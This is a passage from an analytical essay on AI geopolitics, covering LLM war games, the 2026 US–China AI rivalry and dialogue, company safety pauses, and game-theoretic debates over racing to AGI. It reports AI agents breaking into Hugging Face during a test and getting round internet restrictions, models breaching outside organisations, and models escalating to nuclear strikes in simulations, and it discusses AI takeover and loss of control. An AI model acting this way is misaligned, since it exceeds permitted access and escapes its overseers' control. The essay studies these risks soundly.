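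The prompts also matter. In all the games about a rising and a declining power, the models' reasoning favored acting before the balance shifted. This is weak support for Fearon's account of preventive war, because the scenario included a warning to the rising power that its opportunity might not come again. The models were also trained on human writing, including a good deal of Cold War strategy, so their output may repeat the theory rather than test it independently.

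### Why this is evidence about delegation

A president who orders a nuclear strike may die in the retaliation, along with most of the people he knows, while a language model playing a president has no family or city to lose. Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that models may lack any equivalent. States also act through many people, some of whom refuse or delay, as Arkhipov and Petrov reportedly did, but in these simulations one model decides for the whole state and nobody can disobey it.

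In the available comparisons, models were more aggressive than people. Rivera and colleagues say that people in similar war games tend to be more cautious than the models in their study. Payne describes an experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. So we cannot infer from a model's nuclear strike that a government in the same position would have launched one.

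Differences between models weaken that inference further. In one alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for forty turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini reached the threat of a strategic attack in a sixteen-turn game. Only the models changed between the two games, so a theory about how two rival powers behave cannot explain the different outcomes.

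But when a government delegates decisions to AI, the model's own behaviour matters directly. Payne says nobody proposes letting language models decide on nuclear war, but he expects AI to become more involved in choosing targets, assessing escalation and communicating in a crisis. Rivera and colleagues warn that officials may come to follow a model's advice with little thought, in which case the model would in practice be making the decisions. GPT-5.2's results suggest that a ministry that tested a model only in unhurried scenarios could judge it safe and then see it escalate as a deadline approached.

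Newer versions have replaced the models Payne tested, so the scores are of little use to anyone choosing a system today. The need to test a model under time pressure and against opponents unlike itself is more likely to last.

None of these studies compares different numbers of powers. Payne's games always have two, Rivera's have eight, and Intelligence Rising starts with two governments and two firms. The games also differ in their rules, players and length, so comparing their results would not show whether two powers are safer than eight. Researchers could run the same simulation with two, three and five states, which would at least show how the number affects the models' behavior.

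### What citizens would accept

Joint control of a technology would be easier to establish if voters wanted it. In *Public Opinion on Institutional Designs for the United Nations*, Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera (2022) surveyed people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States about possible UN reforms (Ghassim, *International Survey*). Respondents compared imaginary versions of an institution that differed in several features at once. This method, called a conjoint design, lets researchers estimate how much each feature raises or lowers support.

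The six-country survey found widespread support for keeping or increasing the UN's authority over its members. Respondents also liked the idea of giving control to UN bodies that would represent the citizens of every country more directly. In LSE's *New survey finds public support for increasing UN authority over member states*, Koenig-Archibugi says the results disprove the common view that the public is hostile to international institutions. Six countries are limited evidence for such a strong claim, but Ghassim (2024), in *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit*, reports that different scholars consistently find substantial support for more democratic international organisations with wider powers.

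Support varied with the design, with people's political values and with whether their own country would gain or lose influence. The last factor is a serious obstacle, because the strongest states have the most influence to lose. The United States, China and Russia all have vetoes in the Security Council, and a body that represented the world's citizens more equally would weaken that privilege. American negotiators faced a similar problem in 1946, when the United States alone had atomic bombs and so had the most to give up.

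Survey answers also have no direct consequences for the people who give them. Someone who favours a stronger UN in general may change his mind when it rules against his country, or when a politician tells him that foreigners will control its army. A UN with more authority could also fall well short of a world government.

Public opinion could also affect how free a world government would be. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of respondents thought a strong leader or the military could govern their country well. In the countries most likely to join a multilateral AGI project, the figure was 31 percent. On these numbers, a world body that reflected global opinion might be less committed to limits on power than a smaller group of democracies.

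The two percentages are not enough to answer that question. The result covers two forms of rule, so it is weak evidence of how many people would accept a military government in particular. If the 64 percent figure is weighted by population, a few very large countries may account for most of it. Respondents were also asked about their own countries, and someone who would welcome a strong leader at home might be especially likely to resist a foreign one.

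## The present rivalry over AI between the United States, China and others

In the war games, governments and companies raced each other to build a decisive AI. At the end of 2026, the United States and China are far ahead of every other country in AI, but private companies own most of the computers and make most of the decisions about what to build.

### How far apart the two leaders are

The best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones, probably by months. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on many models, gave the American models Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, and GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, scores of 58 and 53 on its index. The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its newest model, which would put it first among models that anyone can download. Differences in score do not convert neatly into time, but Epoch AI, a research organisation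 that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

These comparisons cover only the models that companies let outsiders use. A laboratory may have a much better unreleased model, so the real gap could be wider or narrower. Some Chinese progress may also come from copying American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of training their models on answers collected from Claude through thousands of fake accounts. That method can help a company stay close behind the leader, but it is not much use for overtaking it.

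A seven-month lead is short compared with the four-year American nuclear monopoly. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be decisive, but he assumes an intelligence explosion. If progress is slower, the follower will catch up before the leader can do much with its advantage.

The gap in computing power is larger. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in its dataset and China 15 percent. The dataset covers only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, and Chinese owners publish little, so China's true share is uncertain.

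American technology companies also plan to spend more than Chinese ones. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Alibaba, one of China's biggest technology companies, promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, over three years, and later said it would spend more. Its original promise averages about $18 billion a year, roughly a tenth of the average for the four American companies.

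### A supply chain nobody controls alone

Neither country can make the most advanced AI chips in large numbers by itself.

| What the industry needs | Main suppliers | What China has instead |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designs | Nvidia and other American companies | Huawei and smaller designers |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML in the Netherlands, the only commercial maker | Older ASML machines, and a prototype of its own |
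| Factories | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan | SMIC, which uses older methods |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States | Companies that are still catching up |
| Refined rare earths, used in magnets and chip-making equipment | China, with about 90 percent | – |

In October 2022 the American government stopped most sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. President Trump loosened the rules in December 2025 by allowing Nvidia to sell China the H200, which was not its best chip. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence in November 2026, and that China was ordering few of them. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said this was because China was trying to build its own chips, though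 he thought it was "probably many years behind". He has an interest in saying so because he is defending the controls.

Chinese companies could also use restricted chips by renting them in data centres abroad. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted that too. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures.

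The November rules do not appear to be part of a settled plan. They came during a scandal over alleged Chinese spying at Nvidia, and an economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* says that officials in Beijing blame the rules on divisions inside the Trump administration. That view gives Beijing a reason to court the president and wait.

China can also apply pressure through export controls. It has suspended those on rare earths as part of a trade truce, which The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says will run until 10 January 2027. From 29 December 2026, Chinese exporters will need a permit to sell certain robots and their parts abroad. Restrictions on some AI products are supposed to follow, according to the German investors' article *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), which cites Reuters.

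Unlike the Cold War superpowers, the United States and China depend heavily on each other's economies. Each can badly hurt the other without military force, which may make both careful. But the risk of being cut off also gives each a reason to stop depending on the other.

The AI rivalry between the United States and China matters most in Taiwan, which China claims and which makes nearly all of the world's best AI chips. A war there could close the chip factories. As long as both countries need those factories, both have a reason to leave them alone. Export controls on the chips weaken China's reason, because China loses less from a shutdown if it cannot buy them.

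### Whether there is a state race to AGI

Two countries can compete over chips and trade without trying to beat each other to AGI. In a state-led race, governments would make AGI or superintelligence a goal and direct money and people towards reaching it first.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of the Chinese government sprinting to superintelligence. He argued that Chinese policy concentrated on using AI throughout the economy, and that the idea of such a sprint came mostly from the United States.

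Public evidence from 2025 supports him. In April Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the top body of China's Communist Party, that AI work should be oriented towards applications. In August the government published a plan called "AI Plus", which aimed for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent uptake by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but set no date for AGI. A new national fund for AI had about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion, while the companies behind Stargate, a private data-centre project in the United States, were talking of spending $500 billion.

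Some evidence suggests that China was in the race to build AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention both to developing AGI and to preventing its risks. The founder of DeepSeek describes AGI as his company's aim, and the head of Alibaba said in September 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence. So some Chinese companies were in the race even if their government was not. The government could also have had a secret programme, as the Soviet Union did for biological weapons, but one at the frontier would have needed a large share of the advanced chips that Chinese companies were already short of.

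The American government was not running an AGI project either, though its rhetoric came closer to suggesting one. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to reach AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project. The order that set up the Genesis Mission a year later also drew a comparison with the Manhattan Project, but that programme applies AI to scientific research. Companies do most of the AI development and own most of the computing hardware. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of the computing performance in their global dataset rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to more than 80 percent in 2025.

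By the end of 2026, American leaders were openly describing a race between states. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". (SI, short for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI.) Bessent spoke of "the SI race" and said the United States had to stay ahead (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*).

China's nearest equivalent to a Manhattan Project is its effort to build chipmaking machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret, state-backed programme had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which only ASML sells, though the prototype had not yet produced a working chip. This is a serious national effort to catch up, and success would remove the main limit on Chinese AI companies. A government might also want such a machine simply to protect itself from American export controls.

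There is no good public evidence that the Chinese government has adopted the goal that American officials attribute to it. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that talk of a race could be dangerous even if nobody was seriously racing. A Chinese planner who hears the American president say that the winner takes everything has to consider what happens if he means it. If China then starts a crash programme, the Americans who predicted one will feel vindicated. The security dilemma can therefore operate before either side has built the technology the other fears.

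For now, the United States and China are competing mostly over the means of building AI, while companies are competing to build AGI. The formal models of races treat each side as a single player, so they don't fit either contest very well.

### What the companies did

Competition led Anthropic to weaken its safety policy. The policy had committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were not good enough for its next model, whatever its competitors were doing. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). OpenAI had made a more limited change in April 2025, when it allowed itself to relax its requirements if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

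Anthropic's new rule closely resembles the leader's best choice in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leading team is only as careful as its lead allows. A respectable argument for the rule is that if the most careful company stops alone, a less careful one takes its place. But if every company near the front follows the same rule and none has a significant lead, none will pause.

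OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the software company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), says the company then stopped part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also breached outside organisations, suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its report *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September, after an agent got round its internet restrictions, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for public release in October.

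No team in the Intelligence Rising games delayed its most advanced AI for safety, so the real companies behaved better than the players representing them. The comparison is a little unfair to the players, because their final move was to deploy an AI that would decide the whole contest, while OpenAI gave up one of many releases.

Several company heads also said they wanted to go slower. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic immediately committed to letting the evaluators in. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own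 models over safety and security concerns.

Competition should not get the credit for these pauses. They followed embarrassing failures, and the companies had to worry about customers, investors and federal investigators as well as rivals. The pauses were also short, and the rest of the industry kept going. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced a new flagship model eight days later. Still, the episode counts against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. Altman's reply to Amodei is more interesting here because it matched a rival's promise, as players do in a trust game.

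Almost all of this happened between American companies. A two-week pause would use up about 7 percent of a seven-month lead over China, which is not a large loss for a country, but a company whose closest competitor is in the same city may lose its lead in that time. American executives and officials often cite China as the reason for speed, but an American company that slows down has more to fear from its American rivals than from China.

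The American government could remove that fear by requiring all of them to pause at once, but Trump has refused to do so. Before Xi's visit in September he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", as quoted in AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court. In November he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

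His position may have softened a little. Frudd reports that after meeting Xi in November, he said they both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided these did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value". He did not say which regulations he meant.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The two governments had talked about AI before. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people, not machines, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the new talks began in September 2026 as part of a round of trade negotiations. Bessent led the American side and vice-premier He Lifeng the Chinese.

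After Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, each government published its own list of results. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", a channel for reporting incidents and a further exchange by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has the same three items but calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

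The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. It said it respected the American wording and that countries could seek consensus as the technology developed, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Beijing thus avoided both arguing with Trump and endorsing the idea that the two countries were discussing superintelligence.

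Trump and Xi also differed on substance. Trump said that leaving AI where it was "is China's position also". At the White House on 24 September, Xi said instead that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Xi committed himself to very little, but he did not call for leaving AI where it was.

The incident channel is the most practical result. Before the summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed AI agents behaving uncontrollably and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the Arabic news site Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). If an American company's agents escaped and attacked a Chinese bank, for example, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the American government, and a quick, credible warning could prevent retaliation. But Arab48 notes that the White House document left out who would run the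 channel, how it would work and which incidents would require its use.

A crisis communication channel works only if both governments are willing to use it. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. The direct line that the United States and the Soviet Union set up after the Cuban missile crisis was useful partly because both leaders had just learned why they might need it.

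Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent said in early November that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Sharing tests reveals less than sharing models would, but a rival who receives a good test for dangerous abilities also learns which abilities the tester has thought about.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rules. The American and Chinese accounts of that meeting differ more than those from September. Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The Chinese account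 contains nothing about military limits. VOA found no written statement from either side that included the military agreement.

If the agreement exists, it is broader but much vaguer than the one between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. The Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation once. If one approval is enough, an officer could press a button in the morning and leave machines to fight until evening. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Satellites cannot show whether a person or a program chose a target, so the promise, like the ban on biological weapons, would be harder to verify than limits on missiles.

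It is unclear which meeting "next exchange" referred to. The Korea Times took it to mean the meeting of the two presidents. But the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed a separate round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, again under the trade talks. In early December it was still unclear whether that round had taken place or what it had achieved. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December and were expected to discuss AI regulation, among other subjects.

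The advantage of putting AI under the trade talks is that both presidents care about those talks most. But a quarrel over soybeans or magnets could then interrupt the discussion of runaway AI agents. The truce that supports the trade talks expires less than a month after the Miami meeting.

So far the dialogue has not slowed anyone down, and Bessent has said plainly that it will not affect the competition. It is useful because it reduces the risk that one side misreads an accident. This is a modest but real gain for peace, since the two countries started with almost nothing.

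### Europe, China's proposed body and the middle powers

Every other country has to decide how to deal with a technology that two states dominate. The European Union has gone furthest in law. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general models, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is one of these. The developers must test for serious risks, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, testing a model itself, ordering changes and, ultimately, taking a model off the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more.

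These powers reach American and Chinese companies because they apply to anyone who sells in Europe. A developer that has to test its model for European customers may find it simplest to test it once for everybody. This is the best argument that the EU can restrain the United States and China.

But the law has large gaps. It exempts military uses and largely excludes models that a company uses only for its own research, which is where an intelligence explosion would begin. Companies can also keep products out of Europe, as Meta did with some models in 2024. Withdrawing from a market of 450 million people is expensive, but the lost revenue would hardly matter to a company that expected to dominate every market.

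In July 2025 Chinese premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and help poorer countries use AI. Many governments have reason to be interested, since they have had little say in the meetings that Western countries organise, and Chinese companies give away capable models that these governments can run themselves. Such a body could at least keep communication open.

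It is less likely to restrain China, which would found and host it. The United States has little reason to join and has said it rejects global regulation. If other countries divided between a Chinese organisation and an American group of buyers and allies, they would form the two rigid camps that Wayman thought dangerous.

"Middle powers" loosely refers to countries such as Britain, France, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India, which have significant influence but not enough power to lead. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, urged them in January 2026 to act together, saying that "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". Some of them have considerable leverage in AI. The Dutch government could stop exports of ASML's chipmaking machines, and South Korean companies make most of the memory that advanced AI chips need. If the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan agreed to supply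 only projects that accepted inspection, the United States and China would have to take them seriously.

Middle powers can also investigate AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models, and in September 2026 it published worrying results from a version of GPT-6 Astra that it had examined before release. A government with no leading AI company of its own is a more credible judge than the United States or China. However, the institute depends on companies for access, and OpenAI had begun selling the model more than three weeks before the results came out.

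The strongest forms of leverage are hard to use because they would mainly hurt Taiwan and the United States. China already has to manage without ASML's best machines, so a new embargo on them would fall mostly on TSMC and, through it, on American companies. The countries that would have to impose the embargo depend on the United States for their defence, and Taiwan depends on it for survival. ASML's machines also contain American parts, which gives the US government a say in where they are sold. The Netherlands did block sales of these machines in 2019, but those were sales to China, and it acted at American urging.

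Members of a coalition would also be tempted to leave it. Each could profit by selling to a leader that was desperate to buy, and both leaders could offer chips, weapons or lower tariffs to whichever member wavered first. Conquerors in earlier cases of balancing took their opponents one at a time in this way.

An embargo also takes effect slowly, because it stops a leading country from adding AI chips but leaves it with the ones it has. Suppose a country doubles its stock of chips every year. If suppliers cut it off today, in a year it will have half the computing power it had planned. That would seriously set back a project that needs five more years, but a project six months from its goal could finish with the chips already in the country's data centres.

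## The case for one bloc winning the race, and the case against

If the middle powers cannot stop a leading AI project in time, it matters a great deal who gets there first. Many people in American politics and AI companies have concluded that it must be the democracies. Their argument has four steps:

1. Sufficiently advanced AI may give its owner a decisive strategic advantage.
2. Somebody is going to build such AI, probably soon.
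3. An authoritarian state would use that power much worse than a democracy would.
4. A democracy with a comfortable lead could slow down near the end and make the technology safe.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential early case for one bloc winning in *Situational Awareness* (2024), where he wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he argued that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead by doing extra safety work during an intelligence explosion, then use its strength to oversee an international safety regime.

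The same year, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*. Katzke and Futerman quote him as wanting a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority" and hoping for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

Amodei has since added many warnings. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote in January 2026 that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" and that China was the country most likely to overtake the United States, but he also listed AI companies as a danger. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he thought democracies should never use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home, and that he worried automated weapons would leave too few "fingers on the button". Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*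 sums up his advice as outpacing autocracies while taking enough care to avoid catastrophe.

By September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he was asking rival companies to coordinate their pace and saying that AI had begun to improve itself across the industry. Aschenbrenner argues that once this happens, the leader should start using its lead to slow down.

### Running faster or tripping the rival

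Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that a racing state prioritises both avoiding anything that would slow its own work and trying to slow its competitors. A state can try to slow its competitors while accepting delays to its own work. In May 2026 Anthropic argued that democracies already had a substantial lead in computing power and mainly needed to avoid squandering it. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* cites a forecast from Anthropic's paper that Huawei would have only 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The forecast covers only Huawei's chips, but Chinese laboratories also use smuggled chips and American chips in foreign data centres.

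Tighter export controls are the most attractive part of the case for primacy because they could lengthen the American lead without any American laboratory cutting a safety test. But China would see that the controls were designed to make it fall behind, and a state that expects to decline has a reason to fight early. There is also reason to check Anthropic's figures, since the company has a commercial interest in weak competitors and critics have accused it of stoking fear to limit competition, but this does not make the figures wrong.

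### How a race could defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman grant that superintelligence would be decisive and assume that governments are rational and well informed. They argue that on those assumptions a race would be extremely dangerous.

War is the earliest danger. A rival that expected the AI to disable its nuclear missiles might launch a limited attack on data centres and chip factories rather than accept permanent helplessness. It would have to attack before the AI was ready, because afterwards it could no longer deter anyone.

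Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might race without a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals might not understand what was at stake. But then it would have nobody to race against.
- It might hide the project. But rivals could watch its electricity use, its supply chain, its buildings and its researchers.
- Its rivals might expect to win. But they would expect this only in a close race, which would leave no time to spare for safety.

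The last answer is the strongest objection to Aschenbrenner's plan. The United States can be cautious only if it has a large lead, but such a lead would frighten China into attacking. Chinese spying would erase the lead, yet preventing it would give China more reason to use force.

If the leader avoids war, it still has to control the AI it builds. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner's. It would probably have to improve very quickly to get so far ahead of everyone else's AI, and fast improvement leaves little time to develop new methods of control. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes the winner would gain a decisive advantage should think loss of control more likely, and worse, than someone who doesn't. They take no position on how likely it is.

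The remaining danger is that the United States could lose its own democracy, which it was racing to protect, even if it won. Whoever controlled a decisive AI, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over other Americans as over the Chinese, which would make a coup much easier. A rushed and secret project would also give the public no say in designing any safeguards against one.

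This is a strong argument, but it treats awareness as all or nothing. Rivals may know enough to compete and still not notice how close the leader is to finishing. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum essay, notes that two years passed between a defector's revelations about the Soviet biological weapons programme and foreign inspections. A similar delay of only a few months might give an AI project enough time to finish.

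The danger of concentrated power may also fail to deter the people who decide whether to race. A coup would be a disaster for citizens, but an official who expects to be in charge afterwards may not mind. Katzke and Futerman leave out this conflict between officials and citizens because they model each state as a single actor that wants to survive.

### Three papers with different reasons

Rendall and colleagues wrote almost two years later and are much less sure about war. They think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them slow to attack. Cyberattacks might not destroy a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing the data centres of a nuclear-armed state over apparently harmless research. They expect the danger to rise sharply if an intelligence explosion is visibly under way, and think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan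 more likely to end in war.

Rendall and colleagues also emphasise the simpler risk that the United States might race and lose. They find gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan, which assumes that China would let the Americans finish and then either accept their safety rules or be disarmed without unbearable losses. The plan also assumes that the American government would want safety rules, but they think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people intend.

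Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further and question whether winning the race would let a state dominate its rivals. A very advanced AI might dominate today's systems but not a rival's system that is only slightly behind. If AI progress came in numbered levels, a state at level 30 might need its rival to be at level 15 to dominate it. Theft could close such a gap. In 2025, people generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, well below what it takes to keep out the best-resourced governments. An intelligence explosion might open the gap quickly, but it would also make it less likely that any human still controlled the winning AI.

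A lead does not buy every kind of safety, either. They list five catastrophes:

- AI systems with the wrong goals take over.
- Someone uses obedient AI to seize power.
- A state starts a preventive war.
- A series of smaller disruptions ends in collapse.
- People gradually hand control to machines.

Technical work on AI goals directly addresses only the first of these. The others need laws, treaties and institutions, which take more time than a race allows. Racing also hurts the technical work, because if it doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

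Advocates of racing reply that researchers need powerful systems to study, and can use them as assistants. This is fair, but researchers also need somebody to act on what they find, and a test showing that a model is dangerous is of little use if the company feels unable to stop.

Some objections to racing weaken others. If AI will not give anyone a decisive advantage, there is less to win, but a rival also has less reason to start a war. The worst case for everybody may be that AI offers no decisive advantage but both governments believe it does. The three papers are also not independent, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also wrote the one with Rendall.

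### How much trust restraint requires

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present their reasoning as payoffs for two states. The table adds Katzke and Futerman's example and a last column showing how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back before it does better by holding back too.

| Payoff to one state | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | It alone holds back | Confidence needed |
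|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Racing is always better |
| After counting the dangers of a shared race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Racing is always better |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Complete certainty, and then only a tie |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to give the numbers much weight beyond their order, so the percentages are only illustrative. But the order is enough to show a weakness in their argument. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in the third row, yet a state with the slightest doubt about its rival would still race, because it loses nothing by racing if the rival holds back and gains if the rival races. Their case for restraint therefore depends on the extra value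 of cooperation, which raises the payoff from 3 to 5, and they do not estimate how likely governments are to cooperate.

The papers disagree about what it would take to sustain an agreement. Katzke and Futerman think that once leaders understand the danger, imperfect checks and the fear of war might be enough, with little need for enforcement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think enforcement would have to be very strong. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, which would defeat most restrictions. They put more hope in safety research that one country can do alone and give away. The United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want a rogue Soviet officer to launch one. The United States has a similar interest in China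 keeping control of its own AI.

### If the rival races anyway

The obvious reply is that China may race whatever the United States does. There is little public evidence that its government is racing to superintelligence, but it could decide to, and an American president cannot assume it won't.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of why a state might race despite knowing the risk. Suppose American leaders believe that building a superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20 percent chance that China builds one. They consider a Chinese superintelligence just as bad as losing control of their own, whether or not China controls it. They will build, because 10 is less than 20. They would hold back if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 percent. They would also hold back if building carried a separate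 risk of catastrophic war of more than about 11 percent, a risk the example leaves out.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain its rival will race no matter what. They argue that such certainty is unrealistic, since a state that starts racing makes its rival more likely to follow. This is a good reason not to start, but it helps less if the rival has already started.

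In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the answer depends on who is ahead. The table shows how much harm a catastrophe must do, relative to the value of a safe win, before full precautions are the better choice. It is calculated from their formulas for a winner-takes-all race in which luck plays a small part.

| The state's position | If its rival also takes precautions | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
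| Behind by twice what a sprint gains | 3.9 | 17.8 |
| Level | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Ahead by what a sprint gains | Any cost | 2.6 |
| Ahead by twice what a sprint gains | Any cost | Any cost |

A state in the bottom row that took every precaution would still win 82 percent of the time against a racing rival. So the model supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a big lead leaves room for caution. But it also means that "they will race anyway" is a much weaker reason to hurry for the state most likely to win than for one that is level or behind. American companies are months ahead of Chinese ones, and nobody knows whether a Chinese sprint would close that gap.

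A leader that did hold back would also have to trust its own estimate of its lead. If it had missed a secret project, it might be in the situation in the second row while acting as if it were in the fourth.

### One author's odds

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* estimates a 2/3 probability that the leading project tries for dominance and a 1/3 probability that it takes a "multipolar" course. It puts the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, at 1/4 if the project tries for dominance and 3/4 if it takes the multipolar course.

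- One nation dominates: 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6, or about 17 percent.
- No nation dominates: 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, or 25 percent.
- Catastrophe: everything else, or about 58 percent.

These are one person's judgements. The author gives reasons for the low survival rate of a bid for dominance, mainly haste and misuse, but doesn't support the fractions with data or calculations. The next table keeps the 2/3 and 1/3 and changes the survival rates.

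| Survival after a bid for dominance | Survival on the multipolar course | One nation dominates | No nation dominates | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (the author's) | 75% (the author's) | 17% | 25% | 58% |
| 10% | 75% | 7% | 25% | 68% |
| 50% | 75% | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| 75% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 25% | 50% | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| 25% | 90% | 17% | 30% | 53% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 17% | 50% |

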